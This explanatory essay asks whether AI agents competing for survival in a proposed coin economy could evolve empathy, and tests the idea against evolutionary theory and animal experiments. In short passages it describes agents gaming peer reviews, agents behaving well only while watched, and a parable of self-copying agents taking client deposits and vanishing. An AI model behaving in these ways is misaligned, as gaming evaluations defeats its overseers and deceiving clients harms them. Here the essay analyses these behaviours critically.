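# Can empathy and contextual sensitivity in AI arise from survival pressure rather than fine-tuning?

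## What does the hypothesis claim?

The hypothesis claims that empathy and contextual sensitivity could arise in AI systems without anyone training for them. Many AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) would be placed in an environment where they must compete to stay in existence. Agents that misread others would die out, and the survivors would have empathy and a feel for context. The idea borrows from evolutionary biology and from artificial life, the study of evolving populations of programs. By contrast, developers usually get considerate behaviour by training for it. They show a language model (a program that writes text) examples of helpful and tactful answers, or reward it for producing them, until such answers become its default.

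The hypothesis in its present wording comes from *AI Systems Have No Hunger*, a thread that ran from March 29 to April 13, 2026, on the forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the closing post, the author predicts "genuine empathy, contextual sensitivity, and efficiency as byproducts of survival pressure". The author is a self-described outsider, a science fiction writer with no engineering background, who used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for help with the English. One of the long supportive replies came out of a brainstorm between a commenter and another AI. Towards the end, the author writes that the core idea "has been tested", but the testing consisted of conversation. The thread reports no experiment and ends with an appeal for someone to build the proposed system.

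### The proposed system

The design is an economy with one currency, the I-Coin, short for inference coin (inference is the computation a model performs to produce an answer). Each agent holds a balance and spends coins to answer users. It earns coins back from other agents, which read its answers and pay for them out of their own balances, according to how good they judge the work. Judging costs coins too, but it makes the judge more visible, so other agents review and pay for more of its own answers.

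A public health bar shows each agent's balance. The platform promotes agents whose balance is between 90 and 110 percent of the healthy level and demotes those above or below that range. Users can donate coins to an agent in trouble. When an agent's balance reaches zero, the platform permanently deletes it and opens its dataset to the remaining agents, which can take any patterns they find useful. A March 30 post describes a larger role for users, who browse the agents, choose one and pay it, so an agent that impresses its peers but is useless to people declines.

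Four constraints are fixed and do not depend on the competition. No agent may modify its own core architecture, tamper with balances or votes, conceal from humans that it is an AI, or give instructions likely to cause physical harm. After a commenter warned that agents would learn to game the reviews, the author added hidden auditors that hold no coins and give out unpredictable bonuses and penalties. The operators could later remove these auditors to see whether the agents still behaved well.

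The author was encouraged by Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The author reasoned that Moltbook's agents did surprising things with nothing at stake, and so asked what they would do if their survival were at risk. Moltbook also prompted Clark's (2026) essay *Into the mist*, about an internet filling up with AI agents.

### Two routes to empathy

The thread holds two separate arguments for expecting empathy from all this, and its author never pulls them apart.

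One argument, made in the opening post, is that agents that go through scarcity "share a structural condition with humans", and that empathy can grow from that condition, bottom-up, as the primatologist Frans de Waal thought it had in animals. This argument, the scarcity route, is about what an agent undergoes. It doesn't require any agent to reproduce or die, and would apply even to a single long-lived agent with a dwindling balance. But it lacks a step connecting shared scarcity to empathy. Two people can both be poor without either caring about the other, and in the I-Coin economy a peer short of coins is if anything a burden, since whoever pays for its answers pays from its own reserves.

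The other argument, which comes later, is that "the AI that doesn't understand what humans want doesn't get chosen." In this user-choice route, an agent that misreads its users earns less, runs out of money and disappears, so the agents that remain are better at reading users. This doesn't require any shared feeling. The two routes also differ in whom the empathy would be directed toward. Agents share scarcity with each other far more than with their users, while the pressure to be chosen affects only how an agent treats the people who pay.

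Efficiency, the third predicted trait, is the most likely to emerge because cost directly affects the balance. The author wants a brilliant answer that costs 50 coins to lose to an equally brilliant one that costs 10. But this could work against the other two traits, because an agent that asks what a user is going through spends coins that a quicker rival saves.

The author expects most agents to be "mice", which game the reviews and do the minimum. Perhaps one in ten would be a "cat" that people want to keep. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since any large population will contain a few pleasant agents by luck. A fair test would have to find more pleasant agents, or better ones, than the starting population contained.

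### What counts as empathy

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, psychologists use "empathy" to mean several things, and AI is forcing them to be clearer about which one they mean. The differences matter because user choice could produce one kind of empathy without the others.

Suppose an agent with a comfortable balance comes across a starving neighbour, which has three coins left when its next answer will cost five.

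*Cognitive empathy* is working out what another feels, wants or needs, with or without caring about it. For example, the agent sees the neighbour's health bar and increasingly short answers and concludes that the neighbour needs a paying review at once. The agent needs this skill as much to scavenge well as to be a good friend, because the rules let it wait for the neighbour to die and then take what remains.

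*Affective empathy* means that another's state changes one's own, so that the other's distress is also bad for oneself. An agent with affective empathy reacts to the neighbour's low balance somewhat as it would to a fall in its own. This gives it a reason to act, though not necessarily to help. *Empathy and psychopathology in children and adolescents* sets out the distinction psychologists draw between sympathy, which moves a person to relieve the other's suffering, and personal distress, which moves a person to relieve their own. An agent with only personal distress can relieve it by paying the neighbour or by no longer looking at the health bar, and not looking uses less of its own balance.

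*Empathic concern* is the motivation to improve another's welfare for the other's sake. An agent with this motivation would pay for the review even if skipping it carried no penalty and no one would ever find out.

*Contextual sensitivity* is adjusting behaviour to who the other is, what they need and what the situation calls for. An agent that gives two coins to everyone it meets is generous but insensitive. A sensitive agent gives coins to a starving neighbour, gives a prosperous one the blunt criticism it asked for, and checks whether a third is faking its poverty. In people, this sensitivity often accompanies concern. In de Waal's scheme, as *Empathy During Crises* summarises it, sympathetic concern includes an appraisal of the causes and context of the other's emotions. A machine need not have both, and even some people, such as skilled con artists, can have the sensitivity without the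 concern.

The forum author promises agents that are "genuinely — not simulatively — empathic toward humans". That has to mean affective empathy or empathic concern, because an agent that reads people well but feels nothing for them is roughly what the author meant to rule out.

### What selection requires

Survival pressure means conditions in which an agent's behaviour affects whether it persists or leaves copies. Selection is a narrower term for change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. In the biologist Richard Lewontin's standard summary, individuals must differ, offspring must on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reproduces this summary along with the objections to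 it.

The simplest mathematical model is the replicator dynamics, which Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* explains. Take a large population with two types, A and B, that reproduce by exact copying. If A makes up a share p of the population, and the two types leave W_A and W_B copies each on average, then A's share in the next generation is

p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B)

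Suppose 10 percent of agents read users well, and each leaves 1.5 times as many copies as an agent that does not. Their share rises to 14 percent after one generation, passes half in the sixth and is above 90 percent by the twelfth. If both groups leave copies at the same rate (W_A = W_B), the shares stay constant, however harsh the environment. Harshness can therefore change the shares only if the trait affects how many copies an agent leaves.

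The opening post describes little besides deletion, which can only thin out the agents that were there at the start. Godfrey-Smith points out that selection alone creates nothing new. Mutation has almost no chance of producing an eye or a brain without selection, which makes useful intermediates common and so gives the next useful change more places to occur. This requires the winners to multiply. The author addresses this only later, telling a commenter who had asked about sexual selection that people clone, fork and adopt the agents they like. The source of new variation remains vague, and the closest candidate is the material that survivors absorb from deleted agents.

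Permanent death, however, matters less than the author thinks. When a commenter suggested freezing failed agents instead of deleting them, the author refused because "life without death is a game". But freezing an agent has the same effect on selection as deleting it, as long as the frozen agent leaves no copies.

Inheritance may be the hardest part to get right. A language-model agent consists of the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its instructions, and its accumulated memory. If an agent's tact is stored in its memory and its clones start with a blank one, they won't inherit the tact, no matter how many clones there are. Godfrey-Smith gives a similar example from biology, in which taller individuals have slightly more offspring, but their offspring are slightly shorter than they are, and the two effects can cancel.

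*What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, is openly a parable, but it spells out the variation, inheritance and differential copying involved. A coding agent starts with $50, takes freelance jobs, and has orders to copy itself whenever its balance passes $150. It gives the copy a note on how to escape debugging loops. Among the descendants, one underbids the market and thrives, while another takes on jobs that are too hard and goes broke. Another lineage multiplies by collecting 20 percent deposits from clients and disappearing.

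### Learning, prompts and training

An agent can become more considerate without selection. If it loses coins after a curt answer and is gentler next time, it has learned from reward within its own life. Godfrey-Smith observes that in trial-and-error learning, something in the brain registers the good result of a behaviour and produces similar behaviour later. In evolution, the successful variants themselves multiply, and no central mechanism has to track results. The forum author conflates the two when promising AI that "earned that understanding through lived experience", which describes learning.

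An experimenter can tell a language model that it will be shut down if its balance reaches zero, and watch what it does. This creates survival pressure only if the outcome really affects which agents persist or multiply. Otherwise the threat is only text, and the experimenter is observing how the model already responds to such text.

Much of that existing behaviour comes from pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. The model repeatedly guesses the next fragment of a word in a large body of mostly human text, and its weights are adjusted to make the true continuation more probable. People comfort, feed and forgive each other throughout that text, so a model that predicts it well can write such scenes. Fine-tuning is later training that adjusts the pretrained model toward behaviour its developers want, for instance with sample conversations or human ratings. The forum author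 dismisses the result as "simulated behaviors bolted on by fine-tuning". A LessWrong discussion, *does claude really care about you*, contains a similar complaint that training a very different architecture to mimic care does not make it actually feel worse when something bad happens to a friend, as a person does.

Pretraining and fine-tuning both make the hypothesis hard to test. If an experimenter fills the habitat with ordinary chatbots, some may well comfort a starving neighbour on the first day, before any agent has died. The experimenter would have to compare later generations with the first, or start with agents that were never trained on text.

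The fixed constraints raise a similar worry. The original four only forbid things. In a later post, the author widened them into a baseline that orients every agent "toward producing useful output and honestly evaluating others". That is engineered prosocial behaviour, meaning helpful or caring conduct that developers train, prompt or build in. When another commenter called the constraints artificial, the author went back to the narrower version, which is the only one that leaves anything for selection to explain, and described the constraints as the physics of the habitat.

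### Selected for, or a by-product?

Much of the hypothesis's appeal comes from the word "byproduct", which suggests that empathy arises without extra effort. Biologists use the word more strictly. In *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998) sort the features of living things into adaptations, their incidental byproducts and noise. The redness of blood is an example of a byproduct from *Misconception Monday*, a series by the American science-education group NCSE. Haemoglobin is an adaptation for carrying oxygen, and its chemistry happens to make blood red.

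Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, holds that there is selection *for* a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully there. For example, hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises. The two traits spread together because every animal with one has the other, but there was selection only for pumping. An experimenter could check this by muffling the noise while the heart keeps pumping, and then stopping the pumping while the noise continues.

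By this standard, the thread uses "byproduct" loosely. Its author writes that complex behaviours emerge in the habitat "because the alternative is death". But if lacking a trait leads to death, the trait causes survival and is selected for, like the heart's pumping and unlike its noise. The author seems to call the trait a byproduct because nobody planned it, but nobody planned the heart either, and its pumping was still selected for.

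"Empathy" here could mean skill at reading others or concern for them. Selection for reading users correctly would tend to produce that skill only as far as it helps the agent survive, and only towards the users who affect its survival. Concern could still arise as a by-product if the machinery that detects another agent's hunger also makes that hunger distressing. But such concern would use up resources, so selection would favour any variant that could read others without feeling distress. Skill and concern may also not be linked in the first place. *Against empathy-by-default* argues that a competent adult never confuses eating tofu with watching someone else eat it, so feelings about one have no reason to carry over to the other unless a specific evolved mechanism makes them do so. If that is right, skill at reading others will not bring concern with it, and survival pressure can produce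 concern only where concern itself helps the agent survive.

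## How did empathy evolve in animals?

According to the parental-care account, empathy evolved from parents' concern for their offspring, where the benefit of caring about another is most obvious. A newborn rat is blind and cannot feed itself or keep itself warm, so a mother that ignores its calls will soon lose her litter. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* concludes that bird and mammal parents that responded to their offspring's needs kept more of them alive than indifferent parents did, and that over time a youngster's distress signals came to trigger care automatically.

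Care also has to fit what the infant needs. A deaf chimpanzee in a zoo took an intense interest in her infants but lost several in a row, because she could not hear the soft calls an infant makes when its mother is sitting on it or holding it the wrong way. Parental care therefore selects for both concern for the young and skill at reading them, whereas a scavenger needs only skill at reading other animals.

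### From offspring to other animals

The perception-action model, which the psychologist Stephanie Preston proposed with Frans de Waal, describes a mechanism that could extend this response beyond offspring. When an animal attends to another's state, the observer's own representations of being in that state become active. These representations prime the matching bodily responses, such as a faster heartbeat or an urge to freeze, unless something inhibits them. The response is stronger when the other animal is familiar or similar, and when the observer has had the same experience. Species with a larger prefrontal cortex can also work out another's state deliberately, or imagine it when the other is absent.

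The mechanism that makes a pup's cry unpleasant to its mother can produce the same reaction to a distressed adult, if the adult matters enough to hold the observer's attention. Oxytocin's effects support this idea. The hormone is involved in birth, nursing and maternal care, and it also affects how some rodents treat distressed adults.

Preston and de Waal come close to treating empathy as a by-product. In their view, a brain that uses shared circuits for perceiving and acting is efficient and fast, and it lets one animal's alarm spread through a herd. Helping relatives and trading favours later brought further benefits but did not drive the original selection. The model mainly explains affective empathy, though, and catching another's distress doesn't always lead to help. In one early experiment, a rat pressed a bar to lower another rat hanging in a harness. In a second, a rat observing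 another receiving electric shocks retreated to the farthest corner and crouched there.

### When helping pays

Any tendency to help has to survive its own cost. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that it can, if the animals that receive help tend to carry the same tendency. Suppose helping costs the helper c offspring and gives its partner b extra ones. Let p be the share of helpers in the population, and let r be assortment, which runs from 0 when partners meet at random to 1 when helpers meet only helpers. A helper's partner is then a helper with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a non-helper's partner is one with probability (1 − r)p. If every animal would otherwise leave w offspring, the averages are

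W_helper = w − c + b[r + (1 − r)p]

W_non-helper = w + b(1 − r)p

The difference between them is rb − c, so helpers leave more copies when rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. Suppose a rat that shares food has one fewer future offspring and its partner has three more. Between full siblings r is 1/2, so rb is 1.5 and the habit spreads. Between half-siblings r is 1/4, so rb is 0.75 and it dies out. Between first cousins r is 1/8, so the partner would need more than eight extra offspring for the habit to spread.

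AI agents copied from one another could have very high relatedness (r in Hamilton's rule). Their human users carry none of the agents' traits, so the rule gives no reason to expect the agents to care for users.

Help between unrelated animals needs another explanation, and in 1971 Robert Trivers proposed reciprocal altruism. He imagined a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody jumps in, and a rescuer who runs a one-in-twenty risk of drowning along with him. If the two later change places, each has exchanged a one-half risk of death for about one in ten. A rescue adds 5 percentage points to the rescuer's risk of death and takes 45 off the drowning man's, so jumping in benefits the rescuer on average if the chance of the favour being returned is better than one in nine.

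Reciprocal altruism only works among animals that meet repeatedly, recognise each other and stop helping those that never return a favour. Trivers suggested that sympathy evolved to direct this help. In his theory, sympathy is sensitive to context, growing with the other animal's need because a favour helps a needier animal more.

Both theories explain why a disposition spread, while the perception-action model describes what happens inside the animal. Neither theory requires the animal to calculate anything. A rat that helps because another rat's distress bothers it may have inherited that disposition from ancestors whose help went mostly to kin.

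### What rodents do for one another

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, put a free rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was trapped in a narrow tube. Only the free rat could open the door, by tipping it over, and nobody had trained it to do so. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door consistently, after about a week on average. In the control groups, where the tube was empty or held a toy rat, only 5 of 40 did. All six females learned to open the door consistently, but about a third of the males did not.

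In another test, the free rat had a second tube containing five chocolate chips. It opened both tubes at about the same speed and ate 3.5 chips on average, leaving the rest to its cagemate. Rats with no trapped companion ate 4.8. The experimenters concluded that the rats were acting to end distress, but said it might have been their own distress rather than the cagemate's.

Avoiding harm is a different test, because the animal has to give up something it already likes. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, trained rats to press either of two levers for a sugar pellet. They found which lever each rat preferred and wired it to shock a neighbouring rat. Nine of 24 rats clearly switched away from that lever. When the neighbour received the same shocks at times unrelated to the lever, none of the eight rats tested switched,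 so the neighbour's distress alone was not enough to make them switch.

The rats gave up at most a little food to avoid shocking another rat. When the harmful lever delivered two pellets and the harmless lever one, three of seven rats still switched to the harmless lever, but none of eleven did when the harmful lever delivered three. The experimenters also found no significant switching among 21 rats trained until their lever preference was a firm habit. The rats that ignored the shocks changed levers for extra food as readily as the others, so they were not simply inflexible. Some rhesus monkeys have given up far more food. In an experiment from the 1960s, one stopped pulling its food chains for five days and another for twelve after seeing that a pull shocked another monkey.

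Prior experience of shocks also mattered. All 24 rats in the main group had received a few shocks beforehand. Only two of the 14 rats that had not been shocked switched, and the difference between the groups was clearest on the first day. This partly supports the scarcity route, because having suffered the same thing made rats more responsive to another's suffering. But rats, as mammals, had already evolved a capacity to respond, and the shocks could not have strengthened that capacity in an animal that lacked it.

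Prairie voles, which form lasting pairs and raise their young together, comfort distressed companions. Experimenters took one vole away from its companion, gave it five mild foot shocks over 24 minutes and brought it back. The companion, which had not seen the shocks, groomed it sooner and for longer than after a separation without shocks. Shocked voles that spent five minutes with their companion showed normal levels of anxiety afterwards, while those that rested alone stayed anxious.

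When a clear barrier separated the two voles, the observer's level of the stress hormone corticosterone rose and closely tracked the shocked vole's. It did not rise when they could touch. A drug that blocks oxytocin in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region active in people who watch someone in pain, stopped the extra grooming. In the lever experiment, shutting down this region also made rats stop avoiding harm.

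All this is good evidence for affective empathy but weaker evidence for empathic concern, since a vole that calms its companion apparently calms itself as well. To test whether people help out of concern or to relieve their own distress, psychologists offer them an easy way to leave, reasoning that someone who only wants relief will take it. The rodents were in closed cages and could not leave. *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice* (Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues, 2026) notes another self-interested possibility, that a rodent attends to a distressed companion to prepare for a threat to itself.

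### Do the rats just want company?

In *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats*, Silberberg, Allouch and Sandfort (2014) argued that free rats open the door of a tube holding a trapped rat because they want its company. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had tried to rule out this explanation by releasing the trapped rat into a separate arena, and nine rats went on opening the door for weeks. But those nine had already spent 12 days opening it and getting company as a reward, so they may have been repeating a habit. In Silberberg's experiments, rats that faced the no-contact arrangement from the start did not learn to open the door. Experienced rats kept touching the door even when this freed nobody, and released rats often went back into the tube.

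That last observation raises doubt about whether the tube is unpleasant at all. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, locked hamsters in a tube for 15 minutes at a time, and the hamsters kept entering it afterwards. Hamsters are solitary burrowers, though, and may mind a tube less than rats do. In the original experiment, recordings contained alarm calls about 15 percent of the time when a rat was trapped and 3 to 5 percent when none was.

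A newer experiment addresses the point about habit. From the first session, Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, kept the rats apart after release. Five of eight still learned to free a cagemate, while none of eight learned to open an empty tube. When the experimenters suppressed activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, rats became less affectionate but kept helping. The groups are small, and the result contradicts Silberberg's without explaining it. Still, a wish for company can't explain all the door-opening, though it may explain much of it in the standard test.

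### Who gets help

Rats are selective about which trapped rats they free. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues tested whether white rats would free trapped rats of their own strain and of a black-hooded strain, and varied which strain the white rats had lived with.

| Trapped rat | White rats that became openers |
|---|---|
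| White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Hooded stranger, no earlier contact with hooded rats | 4 of 16 |
| Hooded cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Hooded stranger, after two weeks living with another hooded rat | 8 of 12 |
| White stranger, helper raised from birth by hooded rats | 1 of 8 |
| Hooded stranger, helper raised from birth by hooded rats | 5 of 8 |

The fostered rats are the most informative because they ignored rats of their own strain and helped the strain they had grown up with, so they cannot have been detecting shared genes. Rats seem to have evolved a rule of thumb to help the kind of animal they have lived with. In the wild those animals are mostly relatives, which keeps r high enough for selection to favour helping, but in a laboratory the rule can be redirected to another strain in two weeks.

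The effect of familiarity varies between species and experiments. Prairie voles groomed stressed mates, siblings and unrelated cagemates, but not strangers of their own species. In the lever experiment, rats shifted away from harming strangers about as much as they did from harming cagemates. Age also matters. In *Neural activation associated with outgroup helping in adolescent rats*, Breton, Eisner and colleagues (2022) found that adolescents freed rats of both strains, while adults were selective. A review, *In search of prosociality in rodents*, counted seven studies that looked for effects of strain or familiarity, and four of them found such effects.

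When Ruzal and colleagues ruled out contact, four of eight rats freed a stranger of the unfamiliar strain, almost as many as freed a cagemate. In the ordinary version of the test, *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats* reports that six of eight rats freed a cagemate and none of eight freed such a stranger. Perhaps rats dislike being shut in with a strange-looking rat more than they dislike helping one. Groups of eight could easily miss a moderate bias, but a second cohort of 56 rats of the hooded strain gave a similar result.

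Either way, these animals adjust their behavior to who the other animal is and what may happen next. Some also adjust it to what the other animal needs. In *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), mice placed with a cagemate in pain licked its injury as well as grooming it generally. Contextual sensitivity in this sense evolved as part of the helping response. It does not always produce kindness, because it leads animals to help familiar animals and withhold help from others.

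### Foxes bred for tameness

Natural selection could well have favored helping in rats and voles, so their helping is poor evidence that empathy can arise as a by-product. The best animal evidence for that idea is a breeding experiment that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959 with about 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. In each generation, the breeders tested how the young reacted to people and let only the tamest reproduce, typically under 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females. They also kept a control line that they did not select for tameness.

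After about 45 years, researchers gave kits from the tame line a test that dogs do well on, in which a person gestures to show where food is hidden. The tame kits used the gestures as skilfully as dog puppies did, and better than kits from the control line. Nobody had bred either line for this ability. By Sober's standard, the breeders selected for tameness, and skill with gestures was a by-product.

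The social skill that came with tameness was probably an old one put to a new use. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes a hypothesis that wild canids already have social problem-solving skills, but fear or lack of interest stops them from using these with humans. Breeding out the fear removes that obstacle. If the control kits were just too nervous to pay attention, that would fit the hypothesis. The fox result would then show that selection for friendliness can bring out an existing social ability, but not that it can create one. The test also measured only part of cognitive empathy, and didn't measure whether a tame fox minds when its keeper is upset.

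The experiment resembles the user-choice route much more than the scarcity route, because people picked the foxes they found agreeable. The foxes didn't compete for food or learn to survive a harsh environment.

Tameness also seemed to bring physical changes that nobody had selected for, including patches of white fur. Scientific American's *Monday Pets* gives one proposed reason, which is that adrenaline and the pigment melanin share a biochemical pathway. Biologists generalised these changes into a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits such as floppy ears, curly tails and piebald coats that selection for tameness was supposed to produce in mammals generally.

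In 2020 the biologist Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed both the domestication syndrome and the history behind it. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that fur farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had been breeding since the late nineteenth century, so his Siberian experiment did not start with wild animals. Some farm foxes were friendly and had spotted coats decades before the experiment began, so some of the changes it is known for were not new. Lord and colleagues also found little evidence that the syndrome appears consistently across domesticated species.

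This criticism weakens the gesture result less, because the control line also came from farm stock. A more serious limit is that the comparison includes only one line bred for tameness. Two closed populations can drift apart by chance over 45 years, and testing more kits from the same two lines would not show whether tameness or chance caused the difference. Finding out would require repeating the gesture test in several lines, each bred separately for tameness.

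### Social animals without broad concern

Meadow voles are close relatives of prairie voles, and the mothers care for their pups, though more briefly and without the father's help. But meadow voles did not groom a companion more after it had been shocked. Researchers have also failed to find consolation in most species of macaque, monkeys that live in permanent groups and have long childhoods. So parental care and group life together are not enough to make animals comfort distressed adults.

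Hamilton's rule can account for both nursing and killing cubs in lions. Lionesses in a pride are usually related, and they hunt together and nurse one another's cubs. When new males take over the pride, they often kill the young cubs. A coalition of males usually keeps a pride for only two or three years, and a lioness with surviving cubs may not breed again for most of that time. If her cubs die, she becomes fertile much sooner. The new males are normally unrelated to the cubs, so r is near zero, and sparing the cubs would use up much of a male's only chance to reproduce.

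All these animals evolved under severe survival pressure, with hunger, predators and early death in every generation. Broad concern for others is nevertheless rare, so survival pressure alone is not enough to produce it. Where care did evolve, the other animal's survival usually helped the carer pass on its genes, through kinship, shared young or future favours. The I-Coin economy gives agents little to gain from each other's survival. An agent's position is closer to the incoming lion's than to the mother rat's, because it can gain a neighbour's dataset when that neighbour dies.

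## When does selection favour concern rather than its appearance?

Suppose three agents each pay the same starving neighbour for a review. The first is concerned for the neighbour. The second calculates that the neighbour will probably repay it. The third is performing for users who like generous agents, and would stop if those users weren't watching. As long as all three pay the same amount on the same occasions, they leave equally many copies, and selection cannot favour one over another, because the replicator equation includes numbers of copies but not motives.

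Economists run into this problem when they model how preferences evolve. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012 working paper; published in *Econometrica* in 2013) notes that if the range of possible preferences is wide enough, none can beat every rival, because some rival always produces the same behaviour and gets the same payoff. So selection can favour concern over its appearance only if concern leads to different behaviour in some situation, or produces the same behaviour with fewer resources.

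### What noticing need is worth

Suppose that helping a partner leaves an agent with 1 fewer future copy. Half the time the partner is in mild need and gains 1 extra copy from the help, and half the time it is in great need and gains 4. Assortment (r) is 0.5. By Hamilton's rule, the net effect of each act of help on the helping trait is rb − c, which is 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5 in mild need and 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 in great need.

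An agent that always helps averages 0.25 per encounter. One that helps only when its partner's need is great gets 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so it averages 0.5. Selection therefore favours perceiving the partner's need if doing so lowers the agent's average by less than 0.25 per encounter. This is selection for cognitive empathy and contextual sensitivity, and it involves no assumption about what the agent feels.

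The figure of 0.25 depends on assortment. When r is 1, as between perfect copies, helping in mild need breaks even, so an agent loses nothing by helping without checking how great the need is. A society of identical clones might therefore be generous but not very observant. When r is 0.25 or less, helping brings no net benefit even when need is great, so the agent has no reason to check need in order to help. Perceiving need is most useful between these two values of r.

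Suppose an agent counts its partner's benefit at half the value of its own, and so helps whenever 0.5b is greater than c. In mild need it compares 0.5 with 1 and refuses. In great need it compares 2 with 1 and helps. If perceiving need takes too many resources, the agent doesn't need a separate rule. It can apply the same weight to the average benefit of 2.5, compare 1.25 with 1, and always help, which is the best an agent can do without perceiving need.

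A fixed rule of helping only in great need does equally well as long as the cost stays at 1 and need is visible. The results differ when costs vary too. The table shows what each agent earns in four equally common situations, with assortment still at 0.5 and no cost for perception.

| Cost of helping | Benefit to partner | Always helps | Helps only when the benefit is 4 | Weights the benefit by 0.5 |
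|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | | −0.06 | 0 | 0.31 |

Selection favours concern only if the agent gives its partner's benefit the right weight. An agent that valued its partner's benefit as highly as its own would help in the third situation, because the benefit of 4 exceeds the cost of 3, and would lose by helping. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, reach the same conclusion more generally. If animals face many opportunities to help, with a range of costs and benefits, Hamilton's rule predicts a uniform level of altruism equal to r. This is a limited form of empathic concern, in which the agent wants its partner to do well, but not as much as it wants to do well itself.

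An agent that stored the four correct answers in a list would also average 0.31, as would one that cared only about leaving copies and calculated rb − c each time. Varied situations favour concern over crude rules, but not over equally flexible alternatives.

### What assortment does to preferences

The example assumed that the agent's weight was 0.5. Alger and Weibull instead let preferences compete to see which ones last. In their model, people in a large population meet in pairs and play a game, where π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y. Each person acts to maximise a utility function, which can take almost any form, but the payoffs determine which utility functions spread. Players know how common each utility function is, but not which one the other player has.

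Meetings are assortative. When everyone plays x and a rare mutant plays m, the mutant meets its own kind with probability r and a resident otherwise, so its average payoff is

(1 − r)π(m, x) + rπ(m, m)

Suppose the residents already choose x to maximise exactly this quantity. Then a mutant can do no better than to play x as well, and any mutant that plays something else earns less. The preference that protects a population in this way is

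u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x), with κ = r

Alger and Weibull call a person with such a utility function *Homo moralis*, and they call κ the degree of morality. The first term is self-interest. The second is what the person would get if the partner did the same thing, which resembles Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow.

One of their illustrations is a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, and mutual defection gives each 3. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. *Homo moralis* always defects when κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperates when κ is at least 2/3. Between full siblings, for whom r is 1/2, it cooperates two-thirds of the time.

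If r is zero, the stable preference is selfishness, because preferences are hidden and a player gets nothing back for kindness its partner cannot see. The model also assumes that both players face the same choices, that they cannot pick their partners, that each knows how common the types are, and, for the main result, that *Homo moralis* with κ = r has a single best reply to its own equilibrium play. Users and agents do different things and belong to different populations, so the result doesn't strictly apply to them. But, like Hamilton's rule, it gives no reason to expect agents to care about users.

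How moral an agent is can also vary with the kind of interaction. Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be fairly moral within the family, where assortment is high, and quite selfish in an anonymous market. This is contextual sensitivity to who the partner is, and it could make an agent treat its copies kindly while caring little about its customers.

*Homo moralis* isn't empathic in any of the usual senses. It considers what would happen if both players acted the same way, and does not care how the partner actually fares. An altruist adds some fraction of the partner's actual payoff to its own. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2023) shows that morality does not always beat altruism when the two lead to different behaviour, contrary to what Alger and Weibull's result seems to imply. In its example, a public goods game, *Homo moralis* sometimes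 counts as stable only because the game has no equilibrium, so there are no payoffs to compare. If players can randomise, the definition of *Homo moralis* can be extended in two ways. Under one, the two types behave differently and altruists invade. Under the other, *Homo moralis* remains stable, but everything it does in equilibrium is also an equilibrium among altruists. So ordinary concern with a weight of r remains a possible outcome, though the model does not single it out.

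Assortment can also fail to favour altruism when relatives compete with each other, which the simple form of Hamilton's rule leaves out. If they compete as locally as they help, the extra offspring of a helped neighbour displace the offspring of other relatives. Akdeniz and van Veelen explain that this competition can completely cancel the benefit of helping, and then altruism does not evolve at any ratio of benefit to cost. AI copies could easily end up in this position. If an agent's forks all bid for the same clients, a fork that rescues another saves a competitor to the other forks. High relatedness would favour concern only if the copies helped each other more than they competed.

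### Judging from another's point of view

Helping an unrelated agent can benefit the helper through reputation, but only if observers judge the help sensibly. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) models people who decide whether to help someone at a loss to themselves, and who may help only those they consider good. There is no official record of who is good, so their opinions differ.

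Suppose Ann refuses to help Ben because she believes he is a cheat. Carl, who thinks well of Ben, sees the refusal. If Carl judges by his own opinion of Ben, he thinks Ann is bad for turning away a good man. If he judges by Ann's opinion, he thinks her refusal was justified. In the model by Radzvilavicius and colleagues, empathy is the probability that an observer judges by the other person's opinion. More empathy leads to fewer unjustified refusals, and so to more cooperation. They also find that empathy can evolve through social contagion, in which people copy others who are doing better.

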